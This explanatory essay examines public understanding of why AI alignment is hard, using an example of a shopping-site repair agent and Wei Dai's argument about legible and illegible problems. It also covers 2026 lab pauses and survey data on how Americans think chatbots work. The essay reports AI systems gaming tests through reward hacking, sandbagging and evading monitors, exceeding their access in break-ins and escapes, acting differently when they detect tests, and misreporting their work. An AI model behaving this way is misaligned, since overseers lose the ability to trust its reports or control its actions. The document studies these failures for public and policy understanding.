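# Public understanding of the difficulty of aligning advanced AI

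## What makes alignment hard, and what it means to understand that

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. For example, a fraudster who has a chatbot write scam letters is misusing a system that does what its user asked. Researchers worry most about misalignment in systems more capable than people, because it could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the system. They disagree about how hard it will be to prevent misalignment.

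Public understanding of why alignment is hard matters because legislators decide what to require of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and voters choose the legislators. Pollsters have often asked both groups whether AI worries them, but have seldom asked whether they know why alignment is hard.

### A coding agent and the double charge

A coding agent takes a description of a software fault and tries to repair it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes such an agent as having two parts, a language model that takes in and produces text, and ordinary code that carries out the commands the model produces. Suppose a company wants an agent to repair a shopping site that sometimes charges customers twice. The site has tests, which are small programs that make a pretend purchase and check the bill.

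Engineers train the agent's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. The language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to a given input. Training begins with numbers that yield gibberish and adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the model predicts human writing well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts practice tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure shifts the numbers to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. Engineers choose the tasks and the scoring, but no line of code determines how the agent will go about a repair, so they can't read one to find out what it will do or delete one if it does the job badly.

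In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises whose instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic searched back through its models and training data for the source of this habit but could not identify a single root cause.

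The scoring adds another difficulty, because the company wants its customers billed correctly but the grader checks only whether the tests pass. The agent can make them pass by repairing the fault, by writing code that recognises the pretend purchases and returns the expected bills, or by altering the tests so that a double charge counts as correct. All three earn the same score. If the agent tries repairing a hard fault as often as it tries altering the tests, but the repair works one time in ten and the alteration works nine times in ten, training reinforces the alteration nine times as often. Researchers call this reward hacking, which Gui defines as earning high reward without completing the intended task.

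Locking the test file removes only one of the shortcuts. An agent can also tailor its code to the tests it can read, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls "visible-test overfitting" and lists separately from tampering with the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this by giving agents tests that checked each feature of a program alone and holding back tests that combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. They did worse on the hidden tests, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program.

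Researchers can also set a task that no honest solution can pass, so that any agent that passes every test has cheated. In one task from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the agent must write a function that detects palindromes and ignores punctuation, but one test passes only if the function rejects the palindrome "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers into their code on at most 2.1 per cent of 145 clearly specified problems, but on 22 to 44 per cent of the nine ambiguous ones. With so few ambiguous problems, the higher figures are rough. One model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted or modified the test file.

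Next the company moves its agent from practice tasks to the live shopping site, which has no tests, only an alarm that sounds when a customer pays twice. When it sounds, an agent that learned to repair faults will look for the fault, but one that learned to make warnings go away may switch off the alarm. Both earned the reward in the practice tasks, so training did not favour one over the other, and the difference appears only in a situation that training did not include. This is the problem of generalisation, in which behaviour learned in training may fail to carry over to new situations, or a bad habit may carry over where nobody expected it.

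In Gui's experiment, the bad habit carried over. He gave leading coding models 20 hard repair tasks from three large open-source projects, on a machine with no network connection and no trace of the finished repairs. The models usually began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, nearly every model searched for a finished answer, first in the project's records and then across the rest of the machine. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak answers, where he thinks the models learned the shortcut. He infers this from their behaviour, since he did not train the models. He also chose tasks hard enough to provoke the search, so his results don't show how often it happens in everyday work.

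The remaining difficulty is that good behaviour under test does not prove good aims. (An AI system's "aim" is an outcome that its behaviour keeps steering towards as circumstances change, whether or not the system has feelings.) Suppose the company, now wary, gives its agent a hundred practice faults with the test file unlocked, and the agent repairs all hundred honestly. This record could come from an agent that repairs faults wherever it works, or from one that leaves the tests alone only when there are signs that someone is checking. More tests of the same kind would do little to show which agent the company has.

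When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported significant rates of the model being aware that it was being tested and reasoning about being graded, though the model did not always put this into words. The company's pre-release tests also did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents later revealed. When its researchers rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, that model took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the figures to infer real-world behaviour. It describes building tests that represent how a model behaves in actual use as an open research problem.

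### How hard researchers think the problem is

None of these difficulties proves that alignment is impossible. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios without choosing among them. In the optimistic ones, techniques that already existed, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable because people cannot dictate values to a system broadly more capable than themselves, so nobody should build such a system.

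Anthropic added that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It compared human oversight to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but the novice cannot spot the grandmaster's. If that comparison holds, a good record from today's models is weak evidence about their successors. The record is much stronger evidence if the comparison fails and future systems have larger versions of problems that engineers can already measure. Much of the disagreement is about which of these is true, and work published in August and September 2026 offers some support to each side.

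The optimists can cite *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known alignment failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, read its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are direct and encouraging evidence about generalisation.

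The paper also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method won on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. For those reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents also did some reward hacking. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that ran the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

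The larger limitation is that all ten failures already had a test to measure them. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as a weakness of the approach, because the agents have nothing to improve against without a test. They also warn that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. Overseeing models more capable than people is its own research area, called scalable oversight, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats it as a separate question from whether AI can speed up alignment work.

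Developers' own ratings of current models are fairly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which presents test results and was released with the model on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model also achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated audit of behaviour. But three weeks earlier, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in cybersecurity exercises had made the company less certain.

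A low rating is also a narrower claim than it may sound. The argument for it in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the models' aims, partly on safeguards that would limit the damage, and partly on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That last claim becomes harder to support as models improve, regardless of their aims. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Opus 5.5 before release, but its review does not provide an outside check on the rating because it looked at the model's effect on AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment (METR, 2026).

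OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was better aligned than its predecessor but that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble that the final behaviour would not reveal. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose without being caught, it succeeded.

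OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors, which is different from evading them unprompted. Still, written reasoning is one of the few ways developers can check what lies behind a model's good behaviour, and researchers already knew it might not last. A paper co-written by OpenAI staff the year before had called it "fragile", as Gizmodo noted. By OpenAI's account, then, Astra behaves better than its predecessor and is harder to check.

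A well-informed reader could come away from all this hopeful or alarmed, and surveys of AI researchers also find a wide range of opinion. People can therefore understand the difficulty of alignment without accepting the pessimists' view. They need to know what the difficulties are and that experts disagree about how far engineering will overcome them.

### Awareness, concern, mental models and understanding

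Surveys tend to conflate several things that a person can have separately, including awareness of a risk and concern about it. Awareness is having heard of the risk, and the best measure is whether people name it unprompted. Concern is how worried people say they are once a survey names the risk. A respondent who had never thought about loss of control until the interviewer described it can truthfully answer "very concerned", so that answer is little evidence of whether someone had thought about the risk before the survey.

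A mental model is a person's working picture of how an AI system is made and why it acts as it does. Some recent American surveys include direct questions about it. A person's mental model determines which remedies seem sensible to them. For example, someone who believes that programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line will conclude that the agent altered its tests because a programmer made a mistake or had bad intentions, and that a competent colleague can remove the offending line. There is no such line, because the behaviour came from training, as someone with a more accurate mental model would understand.

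A person can have a correct mental model of AI without understanding why alignment is unsolved. For example, someone may know that AI systems learn from examples and still assume that thorough testing before release would catch anything dangerous. That person doesn't yet understand that a score can reward the wrong thing, that learned behaviour can change in new surroundings, and that a clean test record can have more than one explanation. To measure this understanding, a survey would have to ask people to explain or apply these points, rather than rate themselves from "not at all worried" to "very worried".

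The research on public opinion of AI is large but scattered. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and treated awareness and knowledge of AI separately from attitudes to its risks. They warn that results depend heavily on question wording. They also found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can be more worried about certain risks or uses.

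### The deficit model

That finding goes against what scholars of the public understanding of science call the deficit model. This is the old and natural assumption that people distrust a science or technology because they know too little about it, and that learning more will bring them round to the experts' view. If the model held for alignment, people who learned why the problem is hard would come to share the worries of the researchers who explained it.

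The best-known quantitative test of the deficit model is *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum and colleagues, 2008), a meta-analysis of 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts held more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was small. It varied little between cultures and rather more between fields of science. Because such surveys measure knowledge and attitudes at the same time, they cannot establish that the knowledge produced the attitudes. On this evidence, the deficit model is weak but not simply false.

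Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 1,500 American adults on climate change and found that the most scientifically literate were the most divided along the lines of their cultural values, rather than the most worried. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills. Government scientists had told the farmers that restrictions on selling sheep would last a few weeks, but the scientists had assumed the wrong kind of soil, and the restrictions lasted years. The farmers' distrust came from this bad advice, so teaching them radiation physics would not have removed it.

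Experts also disagree with one another about alignment, so a listener's agreement with an expert is a poor measure of whether an explanation worked. By that measure, a campaign would have succeeded with a listener who comes away frightened and thinks that engineers forgot a line of code, and failed with one who can explain what went wrong with the shopping-site agent but expects engineers to solve the problem.

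## Wei Dai's argument that hidden problems must be understood before deployment

A company could deploy an AI system far more capable than today's before legislators or the public understand why alignment is hard. Wei Dai has argued that understanding should come first, because decision-makers will not hold a system back for a problem they cannot see. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's introduction to an interview with him, also notes his long-standing work on AI safety and decision theory. He made the argument in November 2025 in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), a short post on the online forum LessWrong that drew a long discussion.

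### The argument

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible, or hidden, problem is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree, but he sorts problems into two groups to keep the argument simple.

Wei Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while it has a legible problem that looks unsolved. A commenter named this the "halt assumption". Most companies, for example, would not release a model that announced a wish to exterminate humanity or helped terrorists build a biological weapon on request. A hidden problem gives leaders no such reason to delay, so there is a high risk that they will deploy a system that still has one.

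If both premises are true, solving a legible problem removes one of the things holding back deployment, which leaves researchers less time to solve the hidden problems. Dai compares this work to research that makes AI more capable, which also brings deployment forward. He concludes that for anyone whose main concern is human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

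Making a hidden problem legible has the opposite effect, because it gives leaders a reason to wait. Dai considers this almost as good as solving the problem. He ranks it above working on a solution directly, since a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't recognise. On this view, explaining a hidden problem to a minister or a chief executive is safety work, and most of its value depends on doing it before deployment.

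### An illustration with invented dates

Suppose the legible problems look solved in 2030, so leaders deploy a very capable system that year, but researchers don't solve the hidden problems until 2034. For four years, the system is in use with dangerous faults that nobody in charge knows about. If faster work on the legible problems leads to deployment in 2028 instead, and the hidden problems still take until 2034, that period grows to six years.

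Now suppose the research goes no faster, but someone makes the hidden problems visible to leaders before 2030. If leaders then wait until 2034 to deploy, the gap disappears. If there is only a 0.3 probability that they wait, and they otherwise deploy in 2030 as planned, the expected gap is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 years.

| What changes | Deployment | Hidden problems solved | Dangerous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
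| Nothing | 2030 | 2034 | 4 years |
| Researchers solve the legible problems two years sooner | 2028 | 2034 | 6 years |
| Leaders see the hidden problems and are certain to wait | 2034 | 2034 | None |
| Leaders see the hidden problems and wait with probability 0.3 | 2030 or 2034 | 2034 | 2.8 years (expected) |
| Researchers solve the hidden problems two years sooner | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |

With these numbers, solving the hidden problems two years sooner does more good than explaining them. The two would do equal good if leaders waited with probability 0.5. Dai's preference for explanation therefore depends on how likely leaders are to act on what they learn. It also depends on his doubt that companies would adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise, and the last row of the table does not include this doubt.

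### Which problems Dai considers hidden

Dai gave no examples of hidden problems in his original post. When readers asked for some, he replied that most people would either not understand any example he gave or dismiss it as not a real problem. He then published a list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025).

Many of the entries are philosophical, such as the foundations of probability, the theory of rational decisions and the nature of moral claims. One is metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Dai thinks this matters in practice because AI systems will need to be competent at philosophy if people are to rely on them for safety research. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment improved their methods because a test scored each attempt. Philosophical questions have no such test, so an AI system could give a persuasive wrong answer and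 researchers could not easily detect the error.

Other entries concern the people who use AI. Power that people gain through AI might corrupt their values, or reveal that their values were already bad. An AI system might manipulate people, intentionally or not. Dai also thinks human morality often comes from competition for status, which can exaggerate arbitrary values until the results are frightening. An AI system that faithfully served such values could have similar results.

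Several of these problems would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because a system that pursues its developers' aims is only as good as those aims. Teaching the whole public why alignment is hard would therefore not address much of Dai's list. He similarly criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has moved from technical research to public outreach, for concentrating too much on the danger that a misaligned AI system will take over. In his view, if someone then announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no reason to hold back, even though other serious problems remained unsolved.

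The difficulties with the shopping-site agent, by contrast, are legible to researchers, who publish papers about reward hacking and about models that recognise tests. These difficulties may still be hidden from a legislator who thinks programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line. One commenter made the general point that a problem is always legible or illegible to somebody in particular.

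Dai finds it hard to be hopeful that anyone can make his whole list legible to the people who matter. He ends *Problems I've tried to legibilize* with an alternative from a discussion with another forum member, which is to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. A leader who accepted this would have a reason for caution even when every known problem looked solved, without first having to study metaphilosophy. But the leader could not tell from the warning when it was safe to stop waiting. Sceptical commenters wanted at least one example of a problem that once seemed esoteric and later proved important. Dai says only that some problems on his list have become more legible over time.

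### Objections and replies

Many of the commenters doubted the halt assumption. The commenter who named it pointed out that alignment is visibly unsolved and leaders are not stopping, and cited a $200 million contract that the Pentagon announced with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The contract shows that a notorious failure does not always deter a government customer. It is weaker evidence of how leaders would treat a far more dangerous system, since officials may have considered Grok's outburst an embarrassment that xAI could quickly correct.

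Another commenter noted that software companies have rushed releases ever since they could fix faults with online updates. A third expected competition to force a release even if leaders had clear evidence of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied to the point about rushed releases by suggesting that his argument replace "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". The logic still works with this change, but it applies to fewer problems. The change also weakens the case for explaining problems, because leaders can understand a problem without letting it delay a release.

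If leaders don't wait for legible problems to be solved either, work on those problems reduces danger without bringing the release forward. Suppose commercial pressure fixes the release in the illustration at 2028, whatever problems remain. The legible problems, due to be solved in 2030, would then stay unsolved for two years after release. Solving them by 2028 would remove those two years of danger, and the hidden problems would stay unsolved for six years after release either way.

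The same disagreement arose over the case that had prompted Dai's post. He had felt uneasy when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment, because he wanted philosophers to work on hidden problems. A commenter replied that Carlsmith would be working on the company's model spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The commenter argued that no company would delay a dangerous system over a poor model spec, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and the system would arrive just as soon. Someone else suggested that Carlsmith could make hidden problems clear to his colleagues at Anthropic, and Dai agreed.

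A different objection is that work on legible problems helps researchers solve hidden ones. Dai attributes this position to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on people's ratings of a model's answers. As Dai restates it, researchers must learn to align current models, a fairly legible problem, to gain the knowledge and skills they need to align much more capable ones. In the illustration, faster work on legible problems would then lead to earlier solutions to the hidden problems as well as earlier deployment. If deployment moved from 2030 to 2028 and the solution to the hidden problems from 2034 to 2031, the gap would shrink from four years to three. If that solution moved only to 2033, the gap would grow to five.

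Dai questions how strong this dependence is, and would ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter went further and argued that progress on legible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The commenter's main example was training on people's ratings, which makes a chatbot more helpful but can also reward answers that only look right to the rater. Another commenter agreed with Christiano on timing, arguing that the best time to work on a danger may be when it has just become visible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in experiments and test remedies.

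Some commenters thought that leaders already understand the problem well enough but think waiting would require too great a sacrifice. One cited power-seeking, the economy and an arms race as the reasons. By this account, people can already reliably avoid a misaligned superintelligence by not building one, but leaders are unwilling to make that sacrifice. If someone found a method of alignment that required little sacrifice, leaders would "magically understand alignment overnight".

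The heads of AI companies may have strong reasons of their own to prevent a loss of control, since they would be among its victims, but a leader who slows down alone may lose investors, customers or the job itself to someone less cautious. A law that made every company wait would remove much of that disadvantage. If the disadvantage is the main obstacle to waiting, it is more important for legislators to understand the danger than for executives to, because only legislators can impose the same delay on everyone.

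### Whether leaders waited in 2026

A 2026 policy change at Anthropic provides some evidence about the halt assumption. In February, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it develops more capable models. It dropped a binding commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic employs many people who study alignment, so ignorance of the problem is a poor explanation for the change, which fits the objection about cost much better.

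OpenAI did stop some of its work that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

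OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Of the new safeguards, monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Company leaders had seen a problem and accepted costs and delays to deal with it, as the halt assumption predicts.

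In 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report on interviews with OpenAI's leaders, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admits that the company already had tools for monitoring what its models intended to do, but had not used them in the test that led to the break-in because it had underestimated the model. Nobody needed a new theory to see this danger in time, but it fell in a blind spot, and blind spots are part of Dai's definition of an illegible problem. Chief executive Sam Altman said that no single event had prompted the slowdown. It followed a series of research findings that showed varying degrees of misalignment while capabilities rose faster than expected.

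OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, and it judged the model's new safeguards sufficient for release. Work on the visible problems allowed deployment to go ahead, which is the mechanism that worries Dai. Whether that was harmful depends on which problems the company had still not seen.

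One of the tests that reassured OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. With production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported the result and noted that the attacks were simulated. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) put the rates at 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The two results can both be correct, because OpenAI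 had tested for a repeat of a failure it knew about, while the institute's test found a different problem that was worse in Astra than in Sol.

On 20 September, a research model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with outside tools. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used.

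Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

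The best evidence for the halt assumption is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra planned for release in October, since the problem was alignment rather than misuse. Mint reported that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

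These cases show that a company will sometimes wait when it can see a problem. They don't show how often, because a company that notices a problem and releases the model anyway has little reason to announce it. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The two training pauses lasted only days or weeks, whereas leaders in the illustration would have to wait four years. According to *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, short pauses may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because disaster could come from many separate directions. Eleven days may be enough time to repair a network, but it is probably too little to find out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

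Frontier developers also kept releasing models while acknowledging some unsolved problems, such as Anthropic's difficulty in building realistic tests. If leaders waited for every legible problem to be solved, this one would have delayed releases throughout the year. A commenter on Dai's post defended such releases by arguing that current models are not that dangerous. That may be right, but then the events of 2026 are weak evidence of what leaders would do with a more dangerous system.

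### Whether the public must understand first

Dai's original argument is about company leaders and policymakers, but he includes the general public among the audiences for his later list, and has counted voters among the key decision-makers. One commenter guessed that society would not let anyone build AI as capable as people if the median voter understood the dangers as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does. This guess again relies on the deficit model, which Dreksler and colleagues' finding about optimism gives reason to doubt, although general knowledge of AI is not the same as understanding its dangers.

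In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give the public a formal part in the decision. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

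The Statement reverses the default Dai describes, in which leaders go ahead unless they see a problem. Under a prohibition, developers would have to convince scientists that their system was safe, so nobody would have to identify a hidden problem to prevent deployment. This is close to Dai's suggestion that leaders assume there are problems they cannot see.

However, the two conditions would not guarantee that anyone had found those problems. Dai thinks that problems hidden from leaders are also more likely to be hidden from researchers, so scientists could reach a consensus while all missing the same problems. The public could also buy in without understanding them. Someone might support superintelligence because they believe programmers can always delete a bad line of code, and their support would count towards the condition as much as anyone else's.

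OpenAI has long defended a nearly opposite view, that people come to understand AI because companies deploy it. Altman made this case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay on how the company would approach AI systems generally smarter than humans. He argued that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and put regulation in place. He added that society can then work out what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low. If he is right, requiring the public to understand AI before deployment would deprive people of the experience they learn from.

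A commenter on Dai's post, whose own views were closer to Dai's, suggested that many safety researchers similarly expect problems to become apparent to everyone as AI improves. In the view the commenter described, this has already been happening, with the release of ChatGPT and news reports of chatbot users developing psychosis. This view also challenges the illustration. If releasing a system in 2028 exposed the hidden problems and helped researchers solve them by 2031, the dangerous gap would be three years rather than the original four.

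That depends on the dangerous faults appearing early, in systems too weak to do much damage. Suppose the shopping-site agent from the previous section switches off the alarm that warns of double charges. Customers complain, the company loses some money, and people learn something about reward hacking. An agent that behaves well whenever it detects signs of checking would not reveal its faults until nobody was checking, and by then it might be running something much more important than a shopping site.

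Gradual release also gives society no protection from accidents that happen before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the September escape happened in training, so a more cautious deployment would not have prevented either. Altman wrote in his essay that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. But the company would first have to notice the shift, and it would probably miss a hidden problem.

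## What Americans believe about how AI systems work

In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, regular chatbot users did no better than everyone else at identifying what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, conducted the survey with the polling firm Tavern Research. The result doesn't fit Altman's argument that people come to understand AI by using it.

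### How people think a chatbot works

Searchlight's analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but the institute also published its full dataset. The education researcher Mishra (2026) used it in *How do people think AI works?* to find out what people know. Some 86 per cent knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 28 per cent said, correctly, that a chatbot guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. Another 45 per cent said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a person in the background writes each answer. The gap between the first two answers is too large to be explained by chance, given the margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

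The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33 per cent thought that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23 per cent thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. That last answer is partly right, since developers also train chatbots on example answers that people have written.

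Among regular users, 27 per cent answered the first question correctly and 44 per cent chose the database. But frequent users and college graduates did better on the second question. This is only weak evidence against Altman, because a single survey can't show whether anyone's mental model changed with use. He was also thinking of AI's benefits and drawbacks, which people can discover without knowing how it works. For example, someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case has learned something useful about chatbots, even if they blame a faulty database.

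The survey included a question about such inventions, which AI researchers call hallucinations. Of the respondents, 51 per cent knew what the term meant, while 21 per cent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI makes things up, but the question tested knowledge of the term, and people may have noticed the inventions without knowing the word for them.

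Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so some of the 45 per cent who chose the database may reasonably have picked it because they had seen a chatbot look things up. The quiz in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts researchers' methods of inspecting language models for non-experts, avoids this ambiguity. Its questions specify a chatbot "that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" and include an internal database among the possible answers.

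Other respondents were probably guessing. The four shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that "not sure" was not an option. In May 2023, the Pew Research Center put a similar question to 5,101 adults and did include that option. Pew's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023) reports that 32 per cent knew that language models answer from word patterns they have learned, and 53 per cent were not sure. At most 15 per cent therefore chose a wrong answer. One of the wrong answers, listed in Pew's *How much do you know about digital topics?*, was that the model searches the internet and summarises the top results.

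The two surveys differ in date and wording, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fewer people firmly believe the database answer than Searchlight's figure implies. If Pew's 53 per cent had guessed evenly among Searchlight's four answers, the correct one would have gained about 13 points and reached 45 per cent, but only 28 per cent chose it. The guesses were therefore not random, and people who don't know how a chatbot works seem to find the database answer the most natural.

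In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of college graduates answered the multiple-choice question correctly, compared with 17 per cent of people with a high school education or less. Nearly all members of Congress have degrees, so the figure for graduates is probably the better guide to what members know.

### What a wrong mental model might lead people to expect

Someone who thinks programmers wrote the shopping-site agent's rules will expect them to find the faulty rule and delete it. The survey's other wrong answers lead to similar expectations. Someone who imagines a database would look for a false entry, and someone who imagines a script would look for its author. In each case, the bad behaviour looks like an ordinary defect that a competent company could remove.

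A legislator with one of these mental models might propose a law that gives companies 30 days to remove any dangerous fault they discover, and consider it demanding but fair. The law would make much less sense to someone who knew that Anthropic had searched its models and training data for the source of a dangerous habit and could not find a single cause.

This is an inference, because the survey measured what people believe about chatbots, not how they would fix them. People also don't always reason from the explanation they chose in a survey. Someone who believes that programmers write every rule may still doubt, after years of using a computer, that programmers can find every mistake. A pollster could test the inference by describing an agent that cheats, asking what its developers should do, and comparing the answers of people with different beliefs about how AI works.

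Searchlight's questions leave out much of how AI systems work. Reading huge amounts of text and guessing the next words is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a grader's scores can make a model more likely to cheat. A respondent who got both questions right could still think of AI as a very good autocomplete and find it absurd that it might have aims its developers didn't intend.

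### What people picture when they think of AI

It is tempting to suppose that Americans get their picture of AI from films. Pew tested something close to this in February 2026, when it asked 5,119 adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. In the results from Pew Research Center (2026), 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. Another 7 per cent named images and videos, and 6 per cent generative AI or language models. The science-fiction group included people who mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*

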